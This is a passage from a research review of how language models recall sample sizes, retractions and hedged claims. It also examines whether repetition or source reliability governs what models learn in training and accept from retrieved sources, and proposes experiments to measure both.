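A score of zero out of 14 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 19%. Some of the 14 misses may also have been answers of "unknown", which the model was allowed to give. Holtdirk and colleagues do not report how often it did. Test statistics are hard to recall because hardly anyone repeats them outside the paper, whereas news stories often mention how many people took part. The papers were also a broad sample of research from 2009 to 2018, not a set of viral findings. The result is good evidence that a model can't supply effect sizes for typical studies from memory, but weaker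 evidence about famous ones.

Their prompt asked for the sample size, but they report no result for it. If they kept the answers, comparing the sample sizes in them with those in the papers would quickly give the first figures.

Models seem to recall a study better when other papers cite it more often. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 to recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, with full references. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 were invented. Among the real papers, those with more citations had more accurate references. The similarity of the generated reference to the real one had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count.

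Niimi identifies two citation thresholds. At about 90 citations, the model began to shift from making up plausible references to recalling real ones, and from 1,248 citations it reproduced references almost perfectly. The upper threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper in the group with near-perfect references, so another sample would give a different number. The model still made errors in its references to some papers far above that threshold, including one with 19,612 citations. The model chose which papers to recommend, so the results may not apply to papers that someone else picks.

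The order in which details became reliable is more useful for judging whether the model kept the caveats. Accuracy on titles and first authors improved with relatively few citations. Accuracy on co-authors and journal names began to improve only at around 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for highly cited papers. Accuracy on the publication year was almost unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model estimates a plausible year from the topic instead of recalling it.

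A model might produce a sample size in the same way, by giving a number that is typical for the field. An answer of "40 students" could then be right by luck. The model might also mix up similar studies. In the reference with 19,612 citations, it combined a title resembling a survey article's with another paper's authors. It could similarly give one caffeine study's sample size for another. References don't contain sample sizes, so they can't directly test either possibility.

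### Retractions and failed replications

A model that recalls a study may not mention that the journal has retracted it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles and asked whether each had been retracted. They wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases. Even when they correctly identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

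The models rarely reported retractions that had not happened. Across 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, they did so only 28 times when given titles and abstracts, and 55 times when given full texts. A reported retraction is therefore a good reason to check the journal's page, but a "no" from a model is almost no evidence that the article still stands. Thelwall concludes that models have little ability to identify retracted studies unless they check online.

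These were direct questions, so the results belong in the "when asked" column of the scoring sheet. Mentioning a retraction without being asked is a harder test. ChatGPT failed it when it recommended the retracted soy paper to McIntosh and Agrawal. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives another example: the open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct confidently repeated an invalidated claim. These two examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. To measure that, a tester would need to choose retractions from well before the end of the model's training data, since the data can't include retractions made after it ends.

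There is even less evidence on failed replications. Saynova and colleagues tested whether models can identify findings that don't replicate, using 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project that had replicated nine of them and failed to replicate five. They had each of four models answer the original experiments' questions 1,000 times, as if it were a group of participants, and checked whether the answers showed the original effect. They did not ask the models what they knew about the studies.

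The best reported result was an F1 score of 77% for the small open model Mistral 7B. F1 combines the share of predicted replications that were correct with the share of actual replications that the model found. Calling every study replicable would have scored about 78%. Mistral produced usable answers for 11 studies and seems to have classified eight correctly, while always guessing "replicable" would have been right for seven. Two settings scored 80%, but on only five studies each.

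The models had one useful tendency in that they seldom reproduced an effect that had failed to replicate. This may be partly because Saynova and colleagues counted answers that hardly varied as failed replications. The models' training data may also have included descriptions of Many Labs 2. The results cover too few studies to show whether a model would warn a user that a finding had failed to replicate. The simplest test is to ask a model the last follow-up question on the scoring sheet about findings whose replications appeared several years before its training data ended.

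### Claims that carry a hedge

A hedge can also change whether a model rejects a claim. *On Fact and Frequency* (van de Sande, Acar and colleagues, 2025) started with statements about climate change that a model had correctly labeled false. The study reworded each one with six kinds of uncertainty, such as "may", "if" or "it is believed that", and asked the model to label it again. It tested GPT-4o mini and small versions of LLaMA 3 and DeepSeek.

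All three stopped calling the claim false in about 25% of cases, and in about 50% for phrases such as "it is believed that". Many of those answers are defensible, because "some people believe the earth is flat" is a true statement about people. Van de Sande and colleagues do not say which label is correct for a hedged claim. They also counted any answer other than "false" as a change, including those that merely repeated the question.

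The experiment did not test rewording without a hedge. It included only statements that a model had already labeled false, so some labels might have changed after any rewording. The 25% is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of hedging on these claims. The models were also more likely to stop calling a statement false if they estimated that people often make such statements, though the relationship was weak.

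A model should accept the hedged version of an unsettled claim and question the plain one. A tester could ask a model to judge "coffee improves memory" and "coffee may improve memory" in separate chats. If it accepts both without comment, the hedge makes no difference to its judgment. If it accepts only the hedged version but then writes "coffee improves memory" in a list of study tips, it can recognize the caveat but leaves it out of its own writing.

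### Measuring recalled sample sizes

No known study has reported how often a model correctly recalls a study's sample size. Researchers have measured how well models recall test statistics, bibliographic details and retractions, but sample sizes may be easier or harder to recall than any of these.

A small pilot could use studies whose retellings are already well documented. A tester could ask a model with search switched off how many people took part in the original Mozart experiment (36), Wakefield's *Lancet* paper (12) and, if its training data is recent enough, "Your Brain on ChatGPT" (54). The tester could then ask how many people completed the fourth session of the ChatGPT study. An answer of 54 would repeat a mistake common in the news coverage. The right answer, 18, would be less informative, because each of the original groups also had 18 people and the model could be confusing the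 two figures. All three studies are far more famous than most, so good results would show only what a model can do under favorable conditions.

The full experiment would need about 200 findings from small studies, ranging from obscure to widely shared, and a model with a searchable training corpus. The steps would be:

1. **Count the caveats in the corpus.** For each finding, researchers would estimate how many documents state the claim and how many of those include the sample size. They would also record any wrong sample sizes in circulation.
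2. **Test memory.** With search switched off, they would ask about the claim and score what the model volunteers, then ask the six follow-up questions. The claim should appear once on its own and once with the authors' names, which may help the model retrieve the right study.
3. **Test summaries.** They would give the model the full paper and use the same sheet, so that the memory score has something to be compared with.
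4. **Measure lucky guesses.** They would compare each recalled sample size with the true number for a different study in the same field. If a model's answers match the wrong studies as often as the right ones, it is guessing typical numbers.

The fourth step matters most for small studies, because their sample sizes fall in a narrow range and are often round numbers. A model that always answered "40" would be right about the coffee study and several others. Evaluators should also score exact matches separately from near misses, since a near miss such as 38 might be a good guess, while an exact match on an unusual number such as 37 is more likely to come from memory.

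With 200 findings, a recall rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. If models recalled the sample size much more often for findings whose retellings included it, even among equally famous findings, that would be the first direct evidence that a caveat kept in the retellings can reach a model's answers.

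## Whether repetition or reliability wins during training

A model that affirms the coffee claim but can't give the study's sample size may have learned just what its training text repeated most. That would matter less if the model had also learned which sources are usually right, so that one careful trial could outweigh many lists of coffee facts. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with invented facts, which let them control how often each statement appears and which source it comes from.

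### Why prediction favors common statements

In pretraining, a model incurs a penalty, called the loss, whenever it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Suppose that 80% of the passages beginning "Researchers found that coffee" continue with "improves memory" and 20% continue with "has no effect on memory". If the model gives "improves memory" a probability of *q*, its average loss is:

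loss = −0.8 × ln(*q*) − 0.2 × ln(1 − *q*)

The loss is 0.69 when *q* is 0.5. It rises to 0.93 when *q* is 0.99, because near-certainty produces a large loss on the 20% of passages that continue differently. It is lowest, at 0.50, when *q* is 0.8. Training therefore pushes the model toward the frequencies in the corpus. A chatbot that always gives the most probable answer would then choose "improves memory" every time, even though only 80% of the passages continue that way.

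The same arithmetic helps explain why a model can learn a claim without its sample size. If 10,000 pages repeat the claim and ten give the number of students, learning the number reduces the model's loss on only ten pages. Even if it reduces loss twice as much per page because the number is harder to guess, the total reduction from learning the claim is 500 times as large. A model's weights can store only so much, so storing the claim is a better use of that capacity.

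Reliability can affect what a model learns only because the model predicts each word from the text before it, and that text may identify the source. For example, a model could learn to predict "improves memory" on a lifestyle blog and "has no effect" in a review article.

### How often a model has to see a fact

The best-known evidence on frequency is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, by Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022). They counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarer questions, so those questions weren't simply harder.

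To test whether the documents caused the difference, Kandpal and colleagues deleted all the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy fell most on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The document counts are rough, since only 60% of a sample of "relevant" documents contained any useful information. A plain count was enough for these questions because their answers were undisputed, but a disputed claim needs something like the support ratio.

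*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same relationship in several languages. It appeared early in training and strengthened over time.

Larger models can manage with fewer examples. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics and checked more than 8,900 of the results. For 16 models with a conventional design and a known size, they fitted the formula:

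quality = σ(α × log₁₀ *P* + β × log₁₀ *S* + γ)

Here *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, a proxy for how much the training data covered it. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

In the steep part of the curve, a tenfold increase in model size raised the score by about 0.22 among Llama models, while a tenfold increase in the number of works on a topic raised it by 0.08. At those rates, a model ten times as large could do equally well on a topic with about 1/600 as many works. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from separate fits. The models also selected which papers to list, probably favoring those they had learned best. Still, the largest models of late 2026 may recall sample sizes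 that older or smaller ones missed.

Models can also fail to learn facts until the share of training text containing them passes a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text, but 80% of the details when they made up 40%. Training for longer barely helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, a model with 70 million parameters had still learned almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

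Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack. A model with limited capacity lowers its loss most by learning whatever saves the most loss for the space it takes up, and until a fact is common enough, general patterns in web text are a better use of that space. They derive a minimum frequency for learning a fact:

minimum frequency ∝ 1 / *M*^(α + 1)

In this formula, *M* is the model's capacity, and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. In the experiments, the exponent was about 1.15, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. Whether a model learned the coffee study's sample size therefore depends on both the number's share of the corpus and the model's size, so a page count alone can't show it. Real facts vary more than these biographies did, so the threshold for any one fact will be harder to find.

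Shorter statements were easier to learn. When Gu and colleagues supplemented real Wikipedia biographies with compressed versions giving only a name, birth date and occupation, a model learned up to 20 times as many facts. A factoid is a compressed version of a study, so the shortening that removes the study's caveats may also make the claim easier for a model to learn.

Varied wording also makes repetition more effective. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that answers in German, and then asked it to respond as each chatbot would. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. With 300 paraphrases instead, it succeeded 17% of the time. Dolma's filters remove identical copies of a page but keep reworded ones, so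 the repetition that remains in the corpus may be the more effective kind.

A model may also learn what is typical before it learns anything about a particular case. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a small model as it trained on invented biographies. The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was, then made little progress for a while before learning which details belonged to which person. The delay was longer when the training data included more people. Once the model began to learn about individuals, it also gave overconfident answers about people who weren't in its training data. If models learn sample sizes the same way, this could explain why a model gives a typical sample size for a study it knows nothing about.

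### When the training text disagrees

A model that trains on two conflicting answers can retain both. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained models on biographies that gave 1,000 invented people two different universities or employers. Through the first 40 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, the prediction grew more confident whether or not the biographies conflicted. In the last eight, the model trained on conflicting biographies became less certain as competing answers gained probability. Pham and colleagues could sometimes switch the answer by altering the model's internal activity, but this worked much less well for real-world facts.

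Training a model on a new version of a fact may not remove the old version. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, then continued training them on text that gave new answers. The models gave the new answers to open questions, but accepted both the old and new answers when asked whether a particular answer was correct. A model that first learned that coffee improves memory, then trained on a large trial finding no benefit, might therefore describe that trial when asked what coffee does to memory, yet still answer yes to "Does coffee improve memory?"

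The models also learned to recognize a correct answer before they could produce it. If a model doesn't give a study's sample size in response to an open question, a tester could ask in separate chats whether 40 people took part, which is the correct number, and whether 60 did. A model that consistently accepts 40 and rejects 60 has probably retained some information about the sample size.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, measured how the share of false statements in the training text affects facts a model has already learned. They continued training four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on statements about 52 such facts, written to imitate social media, news, encyclopedias, forums and academic writing. Each fact had one false version, so every false statement about the fastest animal named the tiger instead of the cheetah.

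| False share of the statements | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, with a maximum of about 64% |

Another 25% to 35% of answers typically matched neither version. Among the rest, about 10% were false when 10% of the statements were false, and a little over 40% were false when half the statements were. These rough calculations from the published ranges are close to what frequency alone would predict. The correct answer seems to have gained only a small advantage from being learned in pretraining.

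The paper's abstract reports that over 55% of answers changed when 50% to 100% of the statements were false, which gives a stronger impression than the result at 50%, where no more than 33% changed. The models also trained only on statements about these facts, whereas a normal update would contain very few about any one of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the proportion of false statements affects answers than of how quickly a real model would change its answer.

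### Scattered errors and coherent errors

All the false statements about a given fact in that experiment agreed with one another. Errors on the web often don't, which matters. A coherent error recurs in the same form or follows one rule, while scattered errors differ from one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 math problems to compare the two kinds of error. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the mistakes were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

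Krestnikov measured the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = *P*(correct) / [*P*(correct) + *P*(false₁) + *P*(false₂) + …]

The denominator includes every wrong solution the program generating the errors could have produced, which averaged 12 per problem for the random errors. Correct and wrong solutions were equally common in training, so a model that only matched frequencies would score 50%.

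| Parameters | Correct share against scattered errors | Usual pairwise score against scattered errors | Correct share against one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The largest model favored the correct solution over scattered errors, but no model favored it over the false rule. The last column is slightly below 50% because solutions that followed the false rule were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to receive more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. The small models also gave a lot of probability to solutions that had never appeared in training, so their very low scores against scattered errors don't show that they prefer mistakes.

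The pairwise score, which most earlier studies used, compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time. If a model gives 50% of the probability to the correct solution and divides the rest evenly among 12 wrong ones, each wrong one gets about 4%. The correct solution then wins every comparison, even though the model has only matched the frequencies in its training data. For the largest model, the pairwise score was 37.4 points above chance, but the correct share was only 9.0 points above.

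The first version of Krestnikov's paper claimed that models filter out inconsistent errors. Going from one false rule to two had raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, which looked like strong evidence. But the share of correct answers stayed at about 48%, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

Spreading the errors across many different wrong answers can still help a chatbot user. The chatbot gives only one answer, and the correct one may be the most probable because no single error is common. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct solution received 36% of the probability, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency.

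When the errors followed a coherent rule, frequency determined which solution the model favored. It favored the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The pairwise score is reliable here because each problem had only one false solution.

The contrast also appeared in larger models, with 418 million to 3 billion parameters. They gave the correct solution 54% to 57% of the probability when the alternative contained random errors, and 49% to 51% when it followed the false rule. In a test closer to science trivia, models trained on Wikipedia paragraphs that consistently replaced each name with another, such as France with Japan, showed no preference for the original paragraphs.

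Errors can escape filtering without being identical. In one experiment the wrong solution varied from problem to problem, but the model could predict it from a digit in the question. The correct share fell to between 43% and 45%, although the correct solution still beat the specific wrong one in the corpus. Conversely, one coherent false rule failed to escape filtering. It altered only the first multiplication in a calculation, and the largest model gave the correct solution about 56% of the probability. Krestnikov has no tested explanation, so it is unclear which coherent errors escape filtering.

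### Why a copied factoid may escape filtering

These results come from mathematics, so applying them to science trivia about coffee is an inference. A factoid copied from page to page keeps much the same wording, so if it is false, it resembles a coherent error. The objections to it are more likely to differ from one another. One writer points out that the experiment had only 40 students, another that the benefit was tiny, and another that nobody has repeated it.

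If 40% of the passages about coffee and memory repeated the factoid, and six different doubts each appeared in another 10%, the factoid would be the most common single statement even though most of the passages were skeptical. A chatbot that always gave the most probable answer would repeat the factoid, while one that sampled answers in proportion to their probability would express a doubt 60% of the time. Real models generate one token at a time, and the doubts would share some wording, so the difference would be less clear-cut.

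Training should filter out wrong sample sizes more easily than errors that recur in the same form. In the retellings of "Your Brain on ChatGPT", the figure of 140 participants was an isolated mistake, but at least two pages repeated the claim that brain connectivity fell by 47%. If the math results carry over, training on next-word prediction would not filter out a repeated error like the 47% claim.

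The analogy to math is imperfect. Correct math solutions follow shared rules, so learning arithmetic helps a model predict all of them. No comparable rule determines whether coffee improves memory, so a true factoid may lack even the modest advantage that correct solutions had. But a model that learns a false math rule can use it on thousands of problems, while a factoid is only one claim. Related knowledge, such as the fact that caffeine is a stimulant, may also make some factoids easier to predict. The coffee claim is unsettled, so the comparison only suggests what would happen if it were false.

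### Learning which sources are reliable

Some experiments have found that models can learn to favor the more reliable source from training text alone. In another part of their 2023 study, Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, a fixed share of which agreed with TechNews. Berglund and colleagues then asked the model about the other 20.

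| How often TechNews was right | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Nothing in the training text showed which outlet was right about those 20 chatbots, so the model must have relied on TechNews's record with the other 40. It only had to recall a description, though, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable outlet's descriptions were inconclusive.

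A source's record can also affect how much a model learns from new text. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) gave famous people random aliases and marked each statement linking an alias to a person with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while statements with the other contradicted them. The researchers then trained the model on new statements, some with each tag, without questions that could show which were right. The model later relied more on the new statements with the reliable tag.

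The effect was small and noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. It grew as the tag became more reliable and disappeared when the tag carried no information. In one test, the model learned statements with a new tag better than those with the reliable one, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also did not establish why the main effect occurs, and they tested it only on artificial data.

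This kind of trust can also introduce errors. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model tended to follow it even where other training text contradicted the statement. A model that learned to rely on university websites in this way might also absorb exaggerated claims from a press release about coffee.

Many web pages don't name a source, but their style may be a clue to their reliability. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA 2 on conflicting details about 1,000 invented people, with each version written in a different style. The model favored newspaper style over social media style 61% of the time, and scientific style over social media style 59% of the time. Newspaper and scientific style were tied. A preference for formal writing might therefore help a news story about coffee beat a caption, but it wouldn't help the psychologist's paper beat the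 news story.

Li and colleagues also invented newspaper names and varied how often each newspaper agreed with unsourced text. The model learned to favor the newspapers that agreed with the majority. Training text can show only whether a source agrees with other text, so if most pages repeat a factoid, a source that rejects it appears less reliable on that point. The model could still favor that source if it had agreed with the majority on many other claims, but the majority would have to be right about those.

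A model might even track reliability without names or differences in style to go on. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that if false statements tend to appear together, a statement that follows a false one is more likely to be false. A model that detects this can predict the text better. They trained small models on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. The models first memorized the facts and then learned to separate true pairs from false ones. "True" here meant the most common answer in training, so this too works only when the most common answer is right.

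Ravfogel and colleagues report that events labeled false appeared together in news articles about twice as often as chance would predict, and they cite this as evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text. But the labels record whether an event happened according to the article. If an article accurately reported that a meeting did not take place, the meeting would be labeled false, so the figure is weak evidence about whether misinformation clusters.

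### Training with the web address attached

Developers can identify each page's source by putting its web address before the text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with addresses matched the average test score of one trained on 100 billion tokens without them. Adding quality scores or labels for topic and format made no noticeable difference.

It is unclear whether the benefit comes from knowing the source. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) obtained similar results with short topic descriptions written by a model, such as "Technology leader biography". *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that neither the domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, nor the part after it worked as well as the full address. The part after the domain often names the page's subject, so some of the benefit probably comes from the topic.

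*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* offers two possible explanations, and faster learning is consistent with both. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or the addresses may only help it organize its training text without learning which sources are better.

A more direct test would put different web addresses before the same question. If a model answers that coffee improves memory after a lifestyle site's address but not after a medical journal's, it has learned that the two sources differ. Its answer with no address would show which source it follows by default. That default matters most in practice because users don't normally put an address before their questions.

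### What would have to be true of real corpora

What a model has learned about source reliability can protect it from a popular factoid only if the source is identifiable from the text. A caption copied without its link doesn't name a source, so unless developers add the web address, the writing style may be the only clue.

To look unreliable, the sources that repeat the factoid would also have to be wrong about other things that the rest of the corpus gets right. A news site that is accurate about elections and football but careless about small studies would look reliable. The model would have to learn that a source's reliability can vary by subject, which is harder to infer from a few examples.

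The better source would have to contradict the factoid often enough for the model to learn the contradiction. A single paper reporting a large trial may not be enough, however reliable the journal. Repetition may also overwhelm a preference for good sources, but the experiments with invented outlets and tags did not vary how often each source repeated the disputed claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that repetition can reverse a model's preference when the sources are in the prompt rather than the training data.

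A further problem with caveats is that omitting one doesn't create a conflict. A page that states "coffee improves memory" doesn't directly contradict a paper that reports a benefit in 40 students, so even a model that had learned to give the paper more weight would have no disagreement to resolve in the paper's favor. It would still have to see the sample size often enough during training to recall it.

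### Separating frequency from reliability

With an open model, a tester could start by finding pairs of real claims that appear about equally often in the corpus but come from different kinds of sources, such as research papers and commercial health sites. If the model affirms the claims from research papers more often, reliability may be the reason. But those claims may also be more plausible, or other pages may contradict them less often, so the comparison alone can't show that reliability is the cause.

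An experiment with invented claims could. It would continue the pretraining of an open model, such as an early version of Olmo 3, as follows:

1. Write 400 claims that the model can't already know, each in two versions, such as "borage tea improves balance" and "borage tea impairs balance". Randomly decide which version each source supports, since models may find "improves" more probable from the start.
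2. Invent two websites and give them different records on 1,000 other claims. One might agree with the rest of the text 90% of the time and the other 60%. Swap the names in half the training runs.
3. Make the less reliable site's version of the 400 claims appear 1, 3, 10 or 30 times as often as the other version, with 100 claims at each ratio. Keep the length, style and variety of wording the same for both versions.
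4. Mix these pages into a much larger amount of ordinary web text. Train models of at least two sizes, and add a control run in which both sites are equally reliable.
5. Ask about each claim without naming a source, and record the probability of both versions. Also ask whether each version is true, since a model may accept both.

The results could then go into one equation:

ln(*P*ᵣ / *P*ᵤ) = *b* + *a* × ln(*n*ᵣ / *n*ᵤ)

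Here *P*ᵣ is the probability of the more reliable site's version, and *n*ᵣ is the number of times it appears. *P*ᵤ and *n*ᵤ are the same figures for the less reliable site. The value of *a* measures the effect of frequency, and *b* measures the more reliable site's advantage when both versions are equally common. A model that only matched frequencies would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 2.3, the two versions would be equally probable when the less reliable site's version appeared ten times as often.

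With 100 claims at each ratio, the share of claims on which the better source prevails would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Repeating the experiment with exact copies instead of varied wording would show whether verbatim repetition makes the model more or less likely to adopt a factoid.

Testing whether the model remembers caveats would require a separate set of claims, on which the two sites agree. The tester could include a sample size on 1%, 10% or 50% of the pages that state each claim, putting it on the reliable site for half the claims and on the other site for the rest. If recall depended only on the percentage, that would mean repetition preserves sample sizes. If the model recalled more sample sizes from the reliable site at the same percentage, a source's reputation would help preserve its caveats too.

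## Whether repetition or reliability wins when the model reads sources

A chatbot with web search can pick up the coffee claim even if its training text never included it. If the search returns ten pages about coffee and memory, what the model learned in training about which sources are reliable may help it choose among them. It also has to work out whether the pages offer independent evidence or all repeat the same evidence.

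Suppose that the claim is as likely to be true as false at the start, and that a typical source is right about such claims 70% of the time. One source raises the odds to 7 to 3. If ten sources had each checked the claim independently, the odds would be:

odds = (0.7 / 0.3)¹⁰ ≈ 4,800 to 1

If nine of the ten pages copied the first, the odds that the claim is true are still 7 to 3. A model that counts the copies as independent sources would therefore treat the claim as almost certain, even though it has a 30% chance of being false.

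Chatbots already cite linked websites. In a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, part of a network of 13 fake news sites, for a false claim about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that chatbots spread false claims twice as often in NewsGuard's tests as they had a year earlier. During that year, developers gave the chatbots web access but also made them decline fewer questions, so the increase can't be blamed on web search alone.

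### Separating repetition from independence

To find out what makes a model accept a claim, a tester can keep the claim the same and change one thing at a time: who makes it, how often the text appears, or how many separate sources support it. Schuster and colleagues did this with 13 open models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables about an invented person, place or organization. The tables differed in one detail, such as a person's profession, and the model had to choose which version was right. The versions were equally plausible, and the model couldn't know the answer from training.

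They measured how much the answer changed when the tables named their sources:

source preference = *P*(answer with sources named) − *P*(answer with no sources named)

If a model gives one profession a probability of 50% without sources and 65% when a government registry supports it, its preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. Every question was asked with the tables in both orders, because models tend to favor a particular position.

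All 13 models favored a table with a source over one labeled "No source available". Overall, they ranked government first, then newspapers, with named individuals and social media users at the bottom. Eleven models favored both government and newspapers over both kinds of individual. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. The ranking held for 11 of the 13 models when they could answer that the question couldn't be settled, though most of them rarely did.

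Then Schuster and colleagues set a government source against social media users and strengthened the social media side in three ways.

| Social media side | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| One table that names two users | 6 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30 points |
| The same table twice, from two users | 34 points |

Every model switched to the social media version in both cases where the table appeared twice. When two users shared one table, the models stayed with the government source. Adding a second user to a repeated table made a difference of only about four points, so nearly all of the effect came from the repeated text rather than from a majority of sources.

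The experiment used identical tables, whereas bloggers usually reword a story, and it tested no more than two copies. So it is unclear how much ten reworded posts about coffee would influence a model, but a search that returned the same news agency story from two newspapers would closely resemble the test.

### Training a model to discount copies

Schuster and colleagues first tried instructing the model to assess each source's credibility and disregard simple repetition. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

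Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked better. They made a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and trained it to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. The training minimized:

loss = 0.2 × *D*(original, new without repetition) + 0.8 × *D*(original, new with repetition)

*D* measures how far the new model's answer probabilities are from those of the original model, which always saw each table once. The first term preserves the original preferences between sources, and the second penalizes any change caused by the extra copy.

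The training used newspapers and named individuals as sources, and the tests used government offices and social media users. Combined with an instruction to consider the sources, the training cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to about 9.6, in comparisons between a government source and a table with no source. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. In comparisons against social media users, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

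The model's success with kinds of source it hadn't trained on is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one small model, which chose between two answers without step-by-step reasoning. Deleting identical tables would also have solved the problem here. The method would be more valuable for reworded copies, which are hard to delete automatically, but nobody has tested it on those. A model that has learned to ignore repeated statements might also give too little weight to ten studies that really did find the same thing.

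### Popular outlets and reliable ones

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell a careful news site from a careless one, which is harder than telling a government office from an anonymous user. The study used 132 real news outlets, chosen so that popularity and reliability varied separately, and took the reliability scores from a composite of several published ratings.

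Researchers asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans saw God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a news outlet had given another figure and asked the question again. The outlet's figure was a third of the true one, half of it, equal to it, double it or triple it, regardless of the outlet's reliability. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the researchers compared how much the model's answer changed with the outlet's ratings.

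The change in a model's answer had a correlation of 0.03 with the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Both correlations are weak, though the one for popularity is about twice as large. They may be weak partly because the questions used different units, since a revised national income is a far bigger number than a revised percentage. A second measure avoids this problem by comparing outlets on the same question with the same error. On that measure, models changed their answer more for the more reliable outlet 51% to 52% of the time, where chance is 50%.

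Larger and newer models were no better at taking a source's reliability into account. GPT-5's correlation with reliability was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for the older GPT-4o. However, GPT-5 was the best at accepting figures that brought it closer to the truth and resisting those that didn't. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can judge a figure by reasoning about it, but judging an outlet takes specific knowledge that training may not supply.

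A model might reasonably ignore the outlet if it has only the user's word for what the outlet reported. To check this, Ashkinaze and colleagues told two of the models that a web search had confirmed the report, or presented the report as a retrieved excerpt. The results were similar.

These findings are consistent with the ranking in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. The models in that experiment compared two documents from very different kinds of source and had no prior answer, while the models here compared information from a single news outlet with an answer they had already given. A chatbot might well choose a university over an anonymous account on the coffee claim, yet be swayed equally by a reliable newspaper and an unreliable one.

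### Misjudging a source and failing to act on a judgment

A model can fail to account for a source's reliability in two ways. It might rate a lifestyle site as highly as a careful newspaper, or it might rate the site poorly and still change its answer as much as it would for the newspaper. Better information about sources could fix the first problem but not the second.

To separate how well models judge reliability from how much they act on that judgment, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. The ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published scores, so the models judged reliability moderately well. The size of the change in a model's answer correlated at 0.46 with its own rating, so models acted on their judgment only in part. Multiplying these two moderate correlations gives a weak one of roughly 0.19, and the measured correlation between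 the change and the published scores was even lower, at 0.09.

The 0.46 may be too high. The models seem to have rated each outlet after seeing its figure, so they could have rated some outlets low because the figure looked wrong. Collecting the ratings in a separate chat would prevent this.

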